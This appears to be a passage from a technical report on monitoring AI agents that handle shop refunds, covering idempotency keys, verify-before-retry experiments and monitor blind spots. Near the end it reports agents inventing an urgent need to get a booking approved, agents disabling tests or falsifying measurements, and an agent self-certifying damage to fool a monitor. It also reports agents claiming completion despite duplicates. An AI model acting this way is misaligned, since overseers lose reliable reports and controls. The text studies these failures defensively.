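Only the last column is right in every row, so an agent that follows it doesn't need to know which row applies. RetryBench therefore counts a retry as justified only if a valid key protects it or the evidence rules out every row but the first. A retry with a new key may turn out well by luck, and a test that scores only final results would then give it full credit.

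A key protects a refund only if it stays the same across retries and differs between refunds. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues calculate it as

k = hash(agent, type of action, details of the call, time period),

where a hash function turns these details into a short code. The time period is a weak point. If a program recalculates the key after the period has changed, the retry gets a new key and loses its protection. And if the customer has two damaged items worth 30 euros each on the same order, two legitimate refunds in the same period could get the same key, so the payment company would ignore the second. The shop could avoid both problems by basing the key on the number of the customer's claim.

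This protection also expires. Stripe, a payment company, advises in *Advanced error handling* that programs retry with the same key for up to 24 hours, then stop and find out what happened. After that, Stripe may have deleted the key, in which case it would treat a repeated request as new. Chargebee, a billing company, recognizes repeated requests for only 30 minutes, according to its page *Idempotent requests*. An agent that resumes work after an hour's outage could safely retry a request to Stripe but not to Chargebee.

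Software should choose the key, because models can choose the wrong one. In RetryBench, GPT-5.6 Luna had a valid key and was also shown an invalid one. It used the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt called the invalid one an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key". Two other versions of GPT-5.6 used the valid key every time.

### Verify before retrying

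Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues put a small program between the agent and its tools. It tests the postcondition with a verifier that can answer "true", "false" or "unknown", and proceeds as follows:

1. It sends the request with an idempotency key.
2. If the reply clearly reports success or failure, it stops.
3. If the reply is ambiguous, it waits briefly and then runs the verifier.
4. If the answer is "true", it reports success. If it is "false", it sends the request again with the same key. If it is "unknown", it waits and tries again.
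5. When it runs out of attempts, it reports failure.

If the final answer about an irreversible action is "unknown", the program should report "unknown" rather than "failure". For example, a person who reads "failure" after a refund attempt may well issue the refund again by hand.

In August 2026 they tested the program in 300 simulated runs with one model, Gemini Flash-Lite. In one task, the agent had to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. At the highest fault level, a call had a 35% chance of timing out after the request had gone out, along with smaller chances of other faults. Each percentage below comes from 25 runs:

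| Task and fault level | Duplicates, immediate retry | Duplicates, verify first | Success, immediate retry | Success, verify first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Customer, medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Customer, high | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Invoice, low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Invoice, medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
| Invoice, high | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

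The reduction in duplicates is large and probably not all luck. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues describe it as significant in every setting, but their figures for the customer task at low and medium fault levels narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold. The other agent was also a weak baseline, because they had instructed it to retry without checking and to leave out the keys.

At the highest fault level, every run of the customer task with the new program counted as a success, although 20% of the runs contained duplicates. The task's formal postcondition covers the customer's status and activation date but not the number of welcome messages, so it is too weak to express what the task asked for.

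A separate test on the customer task compared three versions at the medium fault level. Retrying immediately succeeded in about 58% of runs and caused duplicates in 42%. Checking first and retrying only if needed improved these figures to 72% and 28%. Checking without ever retrying did at least as well, with 80% and 20%, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the check. However, the success and duplicate rates add up to 100% for all three versions, so success in this test may have meant little more than not causing a duplicate. That measure would favor a program that never retries, even if some customers never got their welcome message.

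### When the verifier reads stale data

A verifier that reads an outdated list can return "false" when the refund has gone through. Waiting for the list to update solves this if the delay is known, but not if the request is still on its way, because even a current list won't contain it.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) proves this. Suppose an agent can't use keys, and it always completes the task within an hour if the first request was lost. It must then send a second request within that hour. Now suppose the first request wasn't lost but will take effect after two hours. For the first hour, everything the agent can read is the same as if the request had been lost, so it still sends a second request, and later both take effect. For any time limit, a long enough delay produces a duplicate. The agent can avoid this only if it knows the longest possible delay and waits until that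 has passed before it checks.

Li then measured these cases in 25,930 simulated runs with nine models. The main results for the six strongest models, when none of the services had changed, depended on the fault:

- When the write had gone through and only the reply was missing, the models created a duplicate in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked before retrying.
- When the request was still in progress, they did so in 56% of runs. The same check found nothing, so they retried.
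- When the network delivered a request twice, there were duplicates in 74% of runs. The agent received an ordinary success message and had no reason to check anything.

Better checking wouldn't have helped much with the second and third faults. In a test with four models, a program with perfect access to the current state raised the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to only 80%. Adding keys to every service helped far more, reducing duplicates from 28% to 4% of runs even though the agents didn't have to use them. None of the 432 retries that reused a delayed request's original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry.

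Waiting can match this result only when the delay is short and known. With a delay of exactly 90 seconds, a program that waited two minutes before checking succeeded in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour succeeded in only 84% of runs, and the average run took about 50 minutes. A program that attached keys automatically succeeded in 94% of runs and took a minute and a half.

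An unreliable check can be worse than no check. The models duplicated 31% of writes when they could check only records that lagged behind, but 13% when they couldn't check at all. When they had no way to check, they usually asked a simulated operator, who always knew the answer. Real staff won't always know, so this result probably overstates the benefit of asking. In another test, GPT-6 Sol received a message from a safety program saying that the program would verify writes before any retry. The model then asked the operator less often, and its duplication rate on delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%.

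Li's figures apply to the shop's emails. An ordinary mail server offers no idempotency key, and Li found no sign that agents were more careful with emails and other irreversible writes than with reversible ones. The figures don't directly measure duplicate refunds, because the simulation's refund tool is designed to ignore repeats.

### Gaps in the record

A monitor can miss a whole stretch of a session, not just a single reply, for instance because somebody has switched off detailed logging to save computing time. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, observe that standard monitors treat an event missing from the trace as one that didn't happen. In their case study, a rover inspects barrels of nuclear waste with a camera. One rule is satisfied once the rover finds a barrel without a cut and moves on to the next. If the camera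 fails to pick up a cut, a standard monitor counts the barrel as undamaged and reports that the rover has satisfied the rule. To fix this, they record "there is a cut" and "there is no cut" as two separate facts, so that the monitor can have evidence for neither.

The automaton for R2, which requires an identity check before any refund, can handle gaps in a similar way. The monitor keeps the set of all states the session might be in, instead of a single current state. Before the gap, the session was in *Unchecked*. During the gap, the agent may have checked the customer, issued a refund without a check, or done neither, so the set becomes *Unchecked*, *Checked* and *Violated*. A cautious gate blocks the next refund because it might be the first one without a check. If the agent now checks the customer, which takes a few seconds, *Unchecked* drops out of the set and the gate can safely allow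 refunds, although the monitor still can't determine whether a violation happened during the gap.

Numbers can be unknown as well. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) treats imprecise or missing inputs as unknowns in a formula and uses assumptions to narrow them down. Suppose the log for an 80-euro order contains a refund of 20 euros and another of an unreadable amount, x. The total is then 20 + x. Since x could be 60, R1 allows no more refunds without further information. If the shop knows that its agent can't refund more than 40 euros at a time, the total is at most 60, so the gate can safely allow another 20.

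Other methods estimate how likely a violation is. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) says they began with work by Stoller and colleagues, who used a statistical model of the program to fill gaps in its trace and calculate the probability that it had followed a rule. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (2013) describes several such techniques. These methods need a model of how the program normally behaves, so they are better suited to frequent, ordinary events than to an agent's first attempt at something unusual.

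There is less research on handling missing events in systems spread over several computers. *Tooling Offline Runtime Verification against Interaction Models* (2024) describes methods that tolerate missing events in such systems as rare. One difficulty is that a missing event may have happened on any of the machines, at any point between the recorded events.

### Late, physical and social effects

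Even a clear success message may mean only that an effect has started. In *Understanding refund statuses*, Stripe explains that "Refunded" means it has started the refund, which should reach the customer in 5 to 10 business days. If the customer has closed the account, the refund fails, and *Refund and cancel payments* says the money can take up to 30 days to come back. For bank transfers, according to *Refund bank transfer payments*, Stripe sets the status to "succeeded" when it expects the money to arrive, and changes it if the bank sends the money back. If an agent reads "succeeded" and writes "you have received your refund", nobody has checked that the money arrived.

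R1 can also fail without further action by the agent. With some payment methods, a customer's bank may open a dispute while the shop is already refunding the same payment. No gate on the shop's side can block the bank, so the customer may get the money twice.

A monitor can observe physical effects only through sensors or people. If the agent orders a replacement for a damaged lamp, the courier's scanner may record a delivery even though the driver left the parcel at the wrong door. The record would be the same if the customer had received the lamp, so the shop has to ask the customer, request a photograph or accept the scan.

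Social effects are even harder to monitor. A mail server can confirm that it accepted a message, but not whether the recipient read, understood or forwarded it. Suppose a customer returns an engagement ring and the agent sends a correct refund notice to an inbox the customer shares with a partner. The notice satisfies R4 because it reveals no other customer's data, but it lets the partner find out about the planned proposal.

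An effect can also be spread over several agents. Suppose one agent refunds 50 euros on the 80-euro order and another refunds 50 for the same order through a different payment company. Each agent's log shows a refund total below 80 euros. Bollig studies systems in which several monitors each follow their own part of the events and raise a joint alarm as soon as any one of them has conclusive evidence of a fault. In the shop, neither monitor would ever have that evidence, so they would have to share the refund amounts, which add up to 100 euros, and not just their verdicts.

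These cases call for different remedies, depending on why the monitor missed the effect:

- **Unobserved:** The evidence exists, but the monitor doesn't read it. The second agent's log is an example. The shop can fix this by connecting the two logs.
- **Unobservable in time:** The evidence appears only after the decision, or never. A failed refund may come to light weeks later. Bollig describes systems in which every fault eventually shows but no fixed waiting period is long enough to catch them all. Extra logging can shorten the wait only if something records the effect sooner.
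- **Never specified:** No rule mentions the effect. The shop could know exactly who reads the shared inbox, and its monitor still wouldn't object to the notice about the ring. Somebody has to write a new rule first.

### Sensors that the agent can influence

An agent may also control part of the evidence. For example, a monitor might decide whether a refund was justified by reading a field called "damage confirmed" that the agent itself fills in. If the agent writes "yes" whether or not anyone has confirmed the damage, justified and unjustified refunds produce the same observation, and the argument at the start of this section applies.

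The agents that invented an urgent need to get a business-class booking approved did much the same, and training can reward such behavior. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) refers to studies in which agents disabled tests or falsified intermediate measurements, improving their results without making progress on the task. When an agent can modify its own software, such changes may persist and affect later work.

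For damage claims, the shop could rely on the customer's photograph instead of the agent's entry. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that monitors report to people through a separate channel and give the agent no feedback, since an agent that recognizes monitoring may change its behavior. But without feedback, the agent can't learn from the monitor's warnings, so the monitor needs preset conditions for shutting the agent down.

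### Acting without the observation

Sometimes the shop can't get the missing evidence at a reasonable price but still has to decide whether to issue the refund again. It has five main options:

| Option | What the shop gains | What it costs for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Block by default | No second payment | Customers whose first refund failed must wait for staff |
| Cap amounts and rates | A known limit on the total loss | Some legitimate refunds wait when the cap is full |
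| Delay the retry | Time for evidence to arrive | Slower refunds, and no certainty unless the longest delay is known |
| Measure independently | Errors that the agent didn't report | Storage, computing and staff time, usually after the money has moved |
| Accept a stated assumption | Prompt refunds that are correct while the assumption holds | Duplicates without warning when it doesn't |

Which of these is cheapest depends partly on how likely it is that the first request went through. Call that probability p, let D be the cost of a duplicate, and let M be the cost of leaving the customer unpaid until staff sort it out. Retrying costs pD on average and blocking costs (1 − p)M, so retrying is cheaper if

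pD < (1 − p)M.

If a duplicate refund costs the shop 30 euros and a delayed one costs 10 in staff time and goodwill, the shop should retry only if p is below 25%. If a duplicate of the email notice that follows the refund costs 1 euro and a missing notice costs 10, the shop should send the email again unless p is above about 91%. Blocking by default is therefore a good policy for payments without keys but a poor one for routine notices.

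The shop can estimate p from past timeouts that it has resolved. This assumes that the next timeout will resemble the earlier ones, which is least likely during an outage, when many requests fail at once for a new reason. A cap limits the damage if the estimate is wrong. For example, the gate could allow retries only while unresolved refunds total no more than 500 euros. If each refund is 30 euros, the cap covers 16 customers at a time. With one retry each, the shop can lose at most 480 euros to duplicates before staff have to investigate. The gate can enforce this cap without observing any effects, because it only has to count the refunds it has allowed and those that staff have resolved.

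A cap works less well for emails, since a single message can do all the damage. The shop can delay an email to check its wording or address, but the recipient reacts only after the shop sends it. The shop therefore has to write rules about the likely reaction in advance and accept that they will sometimes be wrong.

Independent measurement is worth doing even when the agent reports no problems. In Li's main experiment, agents that had caused a duplicate reported the task as completed 90% of the time, so a person reading their reports would rarely have had a reason to check. The shop could compare the payment company's list of refunds with its customers' claims every morning. If 20 refunds a month were unclear and each took ten minutes to resolve, staff would spend a little over three hours a month on them.

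When the shop relies on an assumption, it should write it down in a form that later evidence can contradict, such as "no refund takes effect more than an hour after the request". In Li's test with widely varying delays, a one-hour limit covered only 82% of cases. The shop would learn from the morning comparison how often its own limit fails, and whether to wait longer or switch to a payment company that accepts keys for every refund.
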